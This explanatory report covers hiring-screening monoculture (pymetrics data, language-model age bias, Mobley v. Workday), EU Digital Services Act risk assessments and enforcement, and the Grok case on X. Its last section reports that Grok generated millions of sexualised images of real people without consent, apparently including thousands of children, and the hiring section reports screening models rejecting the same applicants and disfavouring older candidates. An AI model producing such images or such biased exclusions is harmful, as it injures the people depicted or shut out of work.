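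The first large study of deployed hiring software covers 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model for each position then either recommended them or did not. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people. They counted applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants further.

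Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 percent from all four. The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, about 3 percent of these people would have been rejected from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent from all ten. That figure is less reliable because it represents only about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten.

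In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But few people can apply that widely. When the researchers limited applicants to models connected to the ones they had actually faced, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, they would have needed 10.

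For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as they would be if the companies decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed one reason for employers to agree. Real applicants differ in quality, and the pymetrics data contain no separate measure of it, so some of the extra agreement in those data may have been correct.

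For *Monocultural Biases* (September 2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona asked ten language models from different developers to choose between pairs of invented candidates in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. Coin tosses would exclude about 1 percent of candidates. The models excluded 5.6 percent before post-training and 17.3 percent after it.

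Most of this rise came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what an employer wants. But post-training also made the models less favourable to older candidates in eight of the ten cases. Afterwards, the average exclusion rate was 20.1 percent for the older candidates and 14.5 percent for the younger ones. Each pair had comparable qualifications on average, so this gap is better evidence of a shared error than the overall rise. The models were fairly small and were tested on short profiles instead of full résumés, so the figures may not apply to the systems employers use.

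### *Mobley v. Workday*

An applicant whom many employers reject usually can't tell whether one model was responsible. Derek Mobley believed one was, and in 2023 he sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

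American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer for these jobs. Mobley's lawyers argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and that it took on the employers' legal duties when they let its software decide whom to reject, which they used to do themselves. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California allowed the case to proceed on this theory, without deciding whether the software had discriminated.

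The theory matters because a shared model repeats its errors across employers. Without the theory, Mobley would have to sue the employers one by one, and each could answer that it had turned him down only once. The pattern appears only when someone puts the rejections together, and the vendor is best placed to do that.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other affected people can choose to join. More than 15,000 have done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026, Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss claims against Workday. The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

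Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argued that the case does not concern a single tool. Workday says that two companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age collective.

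If Workday is right about this, the case for a group lawsuit is weaker, and so is the claim that its customers form a monoculture. But separate models do not guarantee independent decisions. Pymetrics trained models for individual clients, using each client's own employees as examples, and those models still rejected the same people more often than chance would predict.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the court will hear the dispute over the age collective on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 people who joined would have to pursue their claims individually, and many would probably give up. Mills also reports that since October 2026, a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The law makes it harder for an employer to blame its software but doesn't settle whether the software's maker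 is liable.

### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the danger is smaller than it looks. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that sharing an algorithm can hurt employers.

Their first point is that the number of jobs does not depend on the screening method. Calculations of repeated rejection count the people whom every employer turns away, but employers still fill their vacancies. Suppose two firms each fill one job from the same three candidates. Each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up without a job, whether the firms share one random ranking or each use their own. Monoculture may change who is left out, but it does not by itself raise unemployment.

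Successful applicants may benefit. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues where each firm filled one vacancy, people who found jobs were happiest with their employers when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had many offers to choose from. But the firms were less likely to hire the strongest applicants than when they used a mix of models.

Repeated exclusion is a harder problem. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will rank a person differently once they gain experience or qualifications, but the update can be slow. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application, so a poor result could hurt an applicant's chances for most of a year.

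They also point out that human judgments are correlated. Recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, so an applicant can meet the same prejudice at one company after another. But the overlap is only partial. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. A Black applicant facing those firms would have had better chances elsewhere, but would lose those chances if every firm used the same biased model.

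The best argument for a shared screening model is that its vendor can correct it for every employer at once. The vendor can test the model on thousands of cases and send all its customers the improved version. Retraining the recruiters at a hundred companies would be slow and expensive, and the results would be hard to check.

A bias test can miss disparities in individual positions if it pools applications across them. Under American guidelines, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from its models before releasing them, and when its researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths test. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that about 11 percent of positions failed it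 for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its official guidance appears to let vendors pool data from many employers, which could hide similar disparities.

Hedden and Raghavan concede that a shared model may be bad at discovering overlooked talent. If it underrates a certain kind of candidate, no employer hires such people, and nobody learns that the rating was wrong. A correction that depends on evidence of past mistakes may therefore never come. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely to identify the better of two options than a single group that pooled everything it knew.

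### What would show which effect is larger

Existing studies can't settle whether employers that share a screening model all reject the same qualified people more often than human recruiters would. The data from real employers don't include a measure of who was qualified, and the experiments that control for qualifications are simulations. Employers could interview a small random sample of the people their model rejects and hire some of them. The performance of those hires would show how often the model is wrong to reject someone. If several employers with the same vendor did this, researchers could estimate how many qualified people all of them reject. For comparison, recruiters could judge the same applications without seeing the model's scores.

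Suppose such a trial covered five employers. Recruiters wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants at each company, and all five reject 1 percent. The shared model wrongly rejects only 10 percent at each, but all five reject 8 percent. The model halves the error rate but makes total exclusion eight times as common. Suppose the vendor then audits the model and cuts its error rate to 1 percent. Anyone wrongly rejected by all five employers is also wrongly rejected by each one, so total exclusion is at most 1 percent, no higher than with recruiters. If the audit cut the error rate only to 5 percent, total exclusion could still be five times as high as with recruiters.

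The trial would also have to measure how long the correction took, since people locked out in the meantime may have spent months without work.

No single employer can run this comparison, because each sees only its own applicants. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to measure how closely different firms' biases match. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, as EU law already requires of the largest online platforms. Pymetrics provided its data voluntarily, under an agreement that ran until the end of 2025. The researchers worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share theirs.

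## Risk assessments by the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which opens platform data to researchers, also requires the largest online platforms to examine their own services for systemic risks every year, reduce the risks they find, and pay an outside firm to check the work. In finance, an overseer can inspect a critical supplier on site, but under the Act the company writes the first account of its own risks. The European Commission, researchers and the public must work from that account or find their own evidence.

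### The yearly cycle

Under Article 33, the Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that these services have the widest reach and so the most potential to affect people. The duties described below do not apply to a service with 44 million users, even if its design is harmful.

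The duties begin four months after designation. The first designated services therefore owed their first assessments at the end of August 2023.

Article 34 tells each company to identify, analyse and assess the risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of its service. It lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression and privacy;
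- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental wellbeing.

The company must judge how severe and how likely each harm is. It must also consider how its advertising, content moderation and recommender systems (the software that determines what each user sees) affect these risks. It must repeat the assessment every year, and also before launching any feature that could seriously change the risks.

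Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. The company must consider how these measures affect people's rights, since a filter that catches more illegal posts will usually catch more lawful ones too.

Under Article 37, the company must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it has met its duties. If the auditor's opinion is less than fully positive, the company has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them.

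Article 40 lets researchers who have been vetted by national regulators request data that a platform keeps private, provided their research concerns systemic risk. Researchers do not need this vetting for publicly visible data, such as public posts.

Article 42 requires companies to publish their risk assessments and audit reports within three months of receiving the audit report, though they can remove confidential information. The first audits covered a full year, so the first reports came out only in November 2024, when some of the assessments were already 15 months old. The gap has since narrowed. Companies were due to submit their 2025 assessments in August and publish them that November, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary Report* (2025).

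If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open proceedings and issue preliminary findings, which the company can contest. A final decision can carry a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. Financial overseers have much weaker power over critical suppliers, whom they cannot fine for rejecting a recommendation.

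### Four kinds of risk and no definition

The act lists the risks but never defines "systemic risk". One libellous post is illegal content, and a million of them might be a systemic risk, but the act sets no threshold. Researchers and campaigners discussed the problem at a workshop in Amsterdam in March 2025. In *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, Jóźwiak concluded from the discussion that, within legal limits, a systemic risk can be whatever the platforms, regulators or auditors say it is.

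Few companies have tried to define systemic risk themselves. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), a paper for the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, found that most of the definitions they offered closely followed the act's wording. X was an exception, writing that bad actors misuse it as they misuse other social media, and that many harms on X extend risks that already exist offline. Watolla objects that this shifts responsibility from the company to the users who misuse it.

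The definition of risk affects what a company has to do. If the danger comes from scammers, the company can remove them without changing its product, but if it comes from a recommender system that shows scams to the people most likely to fall for them, the company has to change that system.

Some workshop participants proposed a broad definition of systemic risk for researchers' data requests, so that researchers could look for risks nobody had yet identified. They proposed a narrower definition, with benchmarks, for the companies' risk assessments. Many others preferred to keep the concept open, because a narrow reading adopted early might be hard to undo.

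### What the platforms published

Nineteen services published risk assessments and audits in late 2024. For the first time, major platforms had to describe publicly how their products might contribute to a range of harms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* calls this an important step forward. The institute was much less impressed with the contents, because many companies wrote about the dangers of what users post but said little about those posed by their own designs.

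Snapchat's risk assessment has seven pages on physical and mental wellbeing, mostly about harmful content. Snapchat also has streaks, which reward users for exchanging messages every day and which some research associates with problematic use. The assessment does not meaningfully examine streaks, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability*, which looked closely at several of the platforms' assessments.

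YouTube considered whether its features could make children behave addictively, and its auditor confirmed that it reminded minors to take breaks, switched off autoplay for them and silenced their notifications at night. But neither YouTube nor the auditor reported whether children spent less time on YouTube as a result, though the company records how long people watch. TikTok described a tool for limiting daily screen time but did not evaluate whether it worked. Documents from American lawsuits indicate that TikTok staff expected such tools to have little effect.

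The auditors judged most of the services "partly compliant" and only Wikipedia fully compliant. An auditor can confirm that a safeguard exists without finding out whether it protects anyone. Ernst & Young, for instance, concluded that Snapchat had "proportionate measures" to protect minors. The state of New Mexico alleges in a lawsuit that Snapchat was receiving 10,000 reports a month of sextortion, in which someone threatens to release a victim's sexual images, and that an employee thought these were a small fraction of the cases. These allegations from an American case don't prove the European audit wrong, but they suggest that the company had numbers an auditor should have asked for. The public audit does not show whether Ernst & Young asked for them.

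Reich and Calabrese (2025) examined six services' reports in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures*, written for the campaign groups Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy. Facebook had sorted 122 risks into 19 problem areas. Instagram's report was nearly identical, even though Instagram has younger users and depends far more on images and celebrities. Google mostly described risks from outsiders misusing its services. All six reports contained little about how recommender systems affect political debate.

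Reich and Calabrese found some strengths, including in X's report, which was clearly organised, gave numbers and cited research for its decisions. X also treated removing posts as a risk in itself, because it can restrict free expression. But X played down its influence on elections, arguing that causation is hard to establish. This is a real difficulty, and one reason the act gives researchers access to data.

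Companies might have created the gaps in the public reports by removing confidential passages. But Reich and Calabrese understood that the public versions were very close to what the Commission received. If so, the Commission did not receive much of the missing evidence either and had to request it separately.

### Three rounds later

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law read the 2023, 2024 and 2025 risk assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, concentrating on fundamental rights. *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found better structure and readability but no meaningful improvement in content. By the third round, every platform's assessment except YouTube's had a section on fundamental rights, and the companies more often admitted that automated moderation could itself harm free expression, though none analysed that harm rigorously.

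TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium". It named five relevant rights but did not explain how it chose them, which were most at risk or how it reached the rating. None of the five platforms meaningfully assessed how its systems affect privacy, although they all collect large amounts of personal data.

The figures that companies publish need careful reading. In the first half of 2025, YouTube users contested 483,750 moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 (51 percent). TikTok received over 3 million complaints and restored about 1.3 million items (43 percent), while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98 percent accurate. ECNL criticises both companies for not discussing these reversals in their risk assessments.

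TikTok's two figures could both be right, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose a platform removes 100 million posts, 2 million of them wrongly. Three million users appeal, and the platform restores 1.3 million of the wrongly removed posts. Its removals are 98 percent accurate, yet 43 percent of appeals succeed. The other 700,000 wrongly removed posts stay down because their authors either did not appeal or lost their appeals. A useful risk assessment would estimate how many such posts there are, which a company could do by having people recheck a random sample of its removals.

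X concluded from user appeals that the labels it uses to restrict a post's reach were about 99 percent accurate. It reported that users had appealed about 2 percent of the labels, and that it had reversed the label in 1 percent of those appeals. At those rates, 100,000 labels would lead to about 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. The 99 percent figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the other 98,000 labels, or account for harmful posts that X never labelled.

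Comparing platforms is even harder because they rate severity on different scales. Watolla's paper draws on the first two rounds of assessments and lists 16 reports. Snapchat uses three severity levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram five, while Google uses no scale. The same tier label can also mean opposite things, since X puts its most serious remaining risks in tier 1, while a higher tier on Facebook's scale means a greater risk.

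Before accounting for its safeguards, Facebook rated the risk from child sexual abuse material as tier 5, hate speech as tier 4 and copyright infringement as tier 2. After accounting for them, it rated all three as tier 2. Facebook's safeguards may be strongest where the risk is greatest, but readers need data on how much illegal material remains to judge whether the tier 2 ratings are justified.

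The European Board for Digital Services, in which the national regulators work together, is responsible for comparing the reports. Every year it must identify the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best ways to reduce them. Watolla found that the Board's first report mainly summarised what companies and campaigners had written, under the same four headings as the act. The Board did not examine which risks were most common on which services, and it declined to call any of the measures it listed good practice.

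All these reviewers want more disclosure, and some work for campaign groups. Still, they read different sets of reports and reached much the same conclusion, and anyone can check that the evidence is missing by looking for the data in an assessment. The reviews cannot show whether the platforms became safer, because a company might improve its product and still write a poor report about it.

### The fine on X

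On 5 December 2025, the Commission imposed the first penalty under the act, fining X €120 million on three grounds. The design of X's blue checkmark deceived users, who had long taken it as proof of identity, because X sold it without meaningfully checking who the buyers were. X's public advertising archive lacked information that researchers needed to detect scams. X also obstructed researchers who wanted to use public data.

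All three grounds for the fine concern transparency and deceptive design. The Commission did not decide whether X had properly assessed its systemic risks or done enough to reduce them. The fine came shortly before sexual images generated by Grok spread on X. The third ground is the most closely related to systemic risk, because outsiders need data to test a platform's claims about itself.

On 15 July 2026, the EU announced that it had accepted X's proposed measures to correct the breaches (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in the case. The Commission's spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence (Cook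 and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

### Cases that test the risk assessments

Several decisions in 2026 went to the risk duties themselves. A preliminary finding is the Commission's provisional view, which the company can still rebut.

| Date | Company | Subject | Duty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' data | Transparency | €120 million fine |
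| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Systemic risk | Preliminary finding |
| First half of 2026 | Meta | Children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram | Systemic risk, including the assessment | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | Temu | Illegal and unsafe products | Risk assessment | €200 million fine |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Systemic risk | Preliminary finding |
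| November 2026 | TikTok | Repetitive content in the "For You" feed | Risk assessment and mitigation | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | Temu | Weak measures against illegal products | Risk mitigation | Preliminary finding |

The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because its 2024 risk assessment was inadequate. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about Temu. The company also failed to examine properly whether its recommendations and influencer promotions were helping to spread illegal goods.

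The Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products from Temu to check the company's estimate of the risk. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained chemicals above legal limits or had small parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.

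Correcting a platform's risk assessment can take more than two years. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024 and fined the company 19 months later. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), the Commission accepted Temu's action plan on 26 October 2026, including a new risk analysis based on Temu's own service and "reliable metrics" for whether its measures work. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so it is due in late February 2027, nearly 28 months after the case began. Customers have continued to buy from the site during the case.

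The Commission pursued risk mitigation separately from risk assessment, because a good assessment does not by itself make products safer. On 17 November 2026 it preliminarily found that Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check those it receives. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026).

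The addictive-design cases will be harder to prove because an outsider can buy a charger and test it, but needs a platform's internal data to measure what endless videos do to a teenager's sleep. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos, could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported a similar finding against Meta in July.

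In the case about children under 13, the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary". Sarah K (2026) explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Meta had not taken proper account of outside evidence about how many young children use its services. If the Commission upholds that finding, a company that ignores independent research will risk a fine.

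### Who gets to decide what counts as a risk

In *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, Eder (2024) makes a hopeful case for the system. Users can appeal when a platform deletes a post, but they cannot appeal the design of a recommender system. People who do not use the platform cannot appeal at all, even if it damages an election in their country. Eder compares a platform to a factory whose emissions affect everyone, which gives the public a reason to regulate it.

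The comparison fails when someone has to set the limit, because a state can measure and cap carbon dioxide, but harm to public debate has no agreed unit. A government that decided what platforms should promote could also influence the debate on which its own hold on power depends. Eder therefore wants the Commission to enforce a procedure and let the standards develop through what he calls a "virtuous loop". Platforms publish assessments, auditors and regulators review them, independent groups criticise them, and the platforms must answer the criticism in the next round. The standards become more exact over several rounds.

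After three rounds of assessments, the evidence suggests that the platforms have not given those answers. ECNL found that governments and law enforcement dominated X's consultations. Facebook listed the topics of the comments it received, but not the main comments or its response to them. The companies did not address published research by groups such as Amnesty International, even though under the act's preamble they should use the best available information. The Commission could fix this part of the process without setting any standard for speech, by penalising companies that do not respond to serious evidence, and its finding on Meta and young children is a step in that direction.

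Reviewers of the late 2024 reports complained that companies ignored design, and design was at the centre of the Commission's cases in 2026. The reviews cannot have prompted the Commission's TikTok investigation, which began before those reports were public, even though the sequence looks like Eder's loop.

Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, doubts that risk assessment can be neutral. She argues that deciding what counts as a risk means deciding how platforms should be governed, and that groups with more money, expertise and access have more influence over those decisions. Her main example is disinformation, which experts and officials widely treat as one of the main systemic risks, although the Act mentions it in the preamble and not in Articles 34 and 35. Researchers still disagree about how common disinformation is, whether it changes anyone's views,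 and whether fact-checking helps. Griffin attributes the consensus that it is a major risk to years of work by politicians, journalists, academics and campaigners.

Eder and Griffin agree that the act leaves the standards open, but they disagree on whether independent groups can shape those standards on fair terms. DSA Observatory (2026) studied these groups and found that they generally saw ample opportunity to influence the meaning of systemic risk while the act was new, but expected that opportunity to shrink. It also found that their influence was unequal and that many joined coalitions because they lacked the resources to take part alone, which supports Griffin's doubts about fair terms.

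Other critics fear that the act threatens lawful speech. More than 50 European organisations warned in September 2025 that broad terms such as "systemic risks" and "disinformation" might lead to violations of freedom of expression, according to ADF International, an advocacy group quoted by Brussels Signal (2025). Griffin describes a case that gives this fear some basis. At the start of the war in Gaza, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the act, publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society groups, and reportedly some Commission staff, worried that he was pushing companies to suppress speech that officials found politically objectionable. Although Breton had not fined anyone, a company that faces a possible fine of 6 percent of turnover may respond to informal pressure.

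As a safeguard, the act also requires companies to assess the harm they do to free expression. Neither the X fine nor the Temu fine punished a company for leaving lawful posts online. The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 on TikTok's "For You" feed comes closer to doing so. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects to a design that shows ever more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who have watched a few. It objects to the repetition, though each video may be lawful. To reduce that repetition, TikTok would probably have to sort lawful videos by subject and show some subjects less often, which means somebody would have to choose those subjects.

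Outsiders have trouble checking how the Commission uses this discretion. It often announces its actions in short press releases instead of detailed, reasoned decisions. Some participants in Jóźwiak's workshop suspected that it also bargained with platforms in private. Others thought some secrecy was reasonable, because revealing too much could weaken a case before it reached court.

Judges could supply part of the missing definition of systemic risk, but they are unlikely to do so in X's lawsuit, because a court can rule on checkmarks and advertising archives without defining the term. A challenge to a final decision on addictive design would raise the question directly. Some of the workshop's participants hoped that the EU's highest court would eventually settle the meaning, while others pointed out that the court tends to be vague about fundamental rights.

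## AI inside a platform: Grok on X and ChatGPT's search function

The European Commission fined X on 5 December 2025 but did not decide whether the company had properly assessed its systemic risks. That question became urgent after 29 December, when, according to The Independent, X let users alter photographs of real people with Grok, the chatbot developed by X's owner, xAI. Many used it to undress women and children in these images.

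### How the images spread

SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) notes that X had been building Grok into its service since 2024, for example to generate pictures and add context to posts. The new function was easy to abuse because a user could send a photo to Grok's public account on X with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture for anyone to see.

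Requests multiplied on 31 December, when Musk shared Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Musk's posts may not explain the whole fourteenfold rise, because the editing function was only two days old at the time.

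Some of the women were famous and others were ordinary X users. "I didn't give you my permission," one wrote on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself. The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, so his post doesn't prove that they caused the record. But X was gaining traffic while other people bore the harm, which gave it little commercial reason to act quickly.

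On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing for any user. After that, the account did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic also reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, told investors that its Grok-related legal risks exceeded €460 million.

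### How many images there were

The two main estimates come from Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| **Images examined** | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to about 8 January |
| **People counted** | Women | Men, women and children |
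| **Share sexualised** | At least 41 percent | 65 percent |
| **Estimated total** | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3 million of 4.6 million |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center used AI to help classify its sample and found 12,995 sexualised images. Of these, 101 appeared to show children. Each image in the sample represents about 230 in the total, so the center estimated that Grok had made about 23,000 sexualised images of children. If the classification was right, sampling error would put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

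The classification is a larger source of uncertainty. The center counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not assess consent, and some images may show adults who asked for them, so three million is not a count of non-consensual images. The 23,000 images of children may not all meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes them that way.

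Musk also sued the center in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. But the newspaper reached its lower figure independently, using two AI models and manually checking some of the results. Even if half of its 1.8 million images were consensual, that would leave 900,000 nonconsensual images over nine days.

For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

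### What the model and the platform each contributed

Grok let users alter the photos, and xAI failed to make it refuse. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

Hacker and colleagues point out that less advanced image models could already undress people in photos. X made such requests convenient and gave the results a public audience. The center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that earlier tools had never had "the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform".

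X's own restrictions help to separate the model's contribution from the platform's. When X limited the function to paying users, the number of public images fell, even though Grok could still make them. On Grok's app and website, which lacked X's audience, people could still make sexual images and spread them elsewhere, but Grok did not publish each one to a social network as soon as it was ready.

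Removing Grok from X would have solved only part of the problem of non-consensual AI images on the platform. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem extends well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into these images.

### The risk assessment that left out Grok

The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risky new features before launch clearly covers a tool that alters photos of strangers and publishes the results. The misuse was easy to foresee because people were already using other tools for the same purpose.

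Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. The act covers a platform's "related systems" as well as its service, so it could apply to Grok even if X argued that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between the two that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X therefore had to include it in the reports. Her argument is strongest for Grok's account, which posts on X, and less clear for the separate app.

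In one of its reports, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it judged its controls to be working. To protect minors, the reports focused mostly on checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Those measures do not protect a child who has never used X but whose photo someone else uploads.

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok. The investigation also covers whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before launching Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission also extended its investigation, open since December 2023, into the risks of X's recommender systems.

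The Commission must already know whether it received that special report. It still has to establish that Grok's functions legally required one, and that X's safeguards were inadequate. The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

Such delays are common. That same day, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements, in a case it opened in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, while millions of deceptive advertisements were viewed billions of times in the EU.

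The Grok case is also politically difficult. In September 2026, the US Justice Department backed X's challenge to an earlier fine. Cook and Chan note that this was the department's second intervention for one of Musk's companies in three months. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the act over images of child abuse, where the illegality is clearest, it will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design.

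### Britain and other countries

Indonesia and Malaysia acted sooner, blocking Grok in January, as Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported. A block works quickly, but it stops people from using the chatbot for ordinary purposes.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

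These powers depend on how people encounter an image. Ofcom (2026) explains that Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share on X, but generally not images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. The Act does cover pornographic images made this way, but the provider's duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, even though it could investigate X for letting similar images spread.

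Other British laws covered part of this gap. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI on 3 February, partly to determine whether they had adequate safeguards against harmful images. Three days later, it became illegal in Britain to create an intimate image of another person without consent, or to ask for one. That rule applies to the person who makes the request, whom the police may find hard to identify.

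In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts without a verified adult age could still reach pornography on X under specific conditions, a fault X fixed after Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation, and Ofcom had not yet decided whether X broke the law over the images in those reports.

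### The EU ban on nudification tools

While these investigations continued, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and those that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

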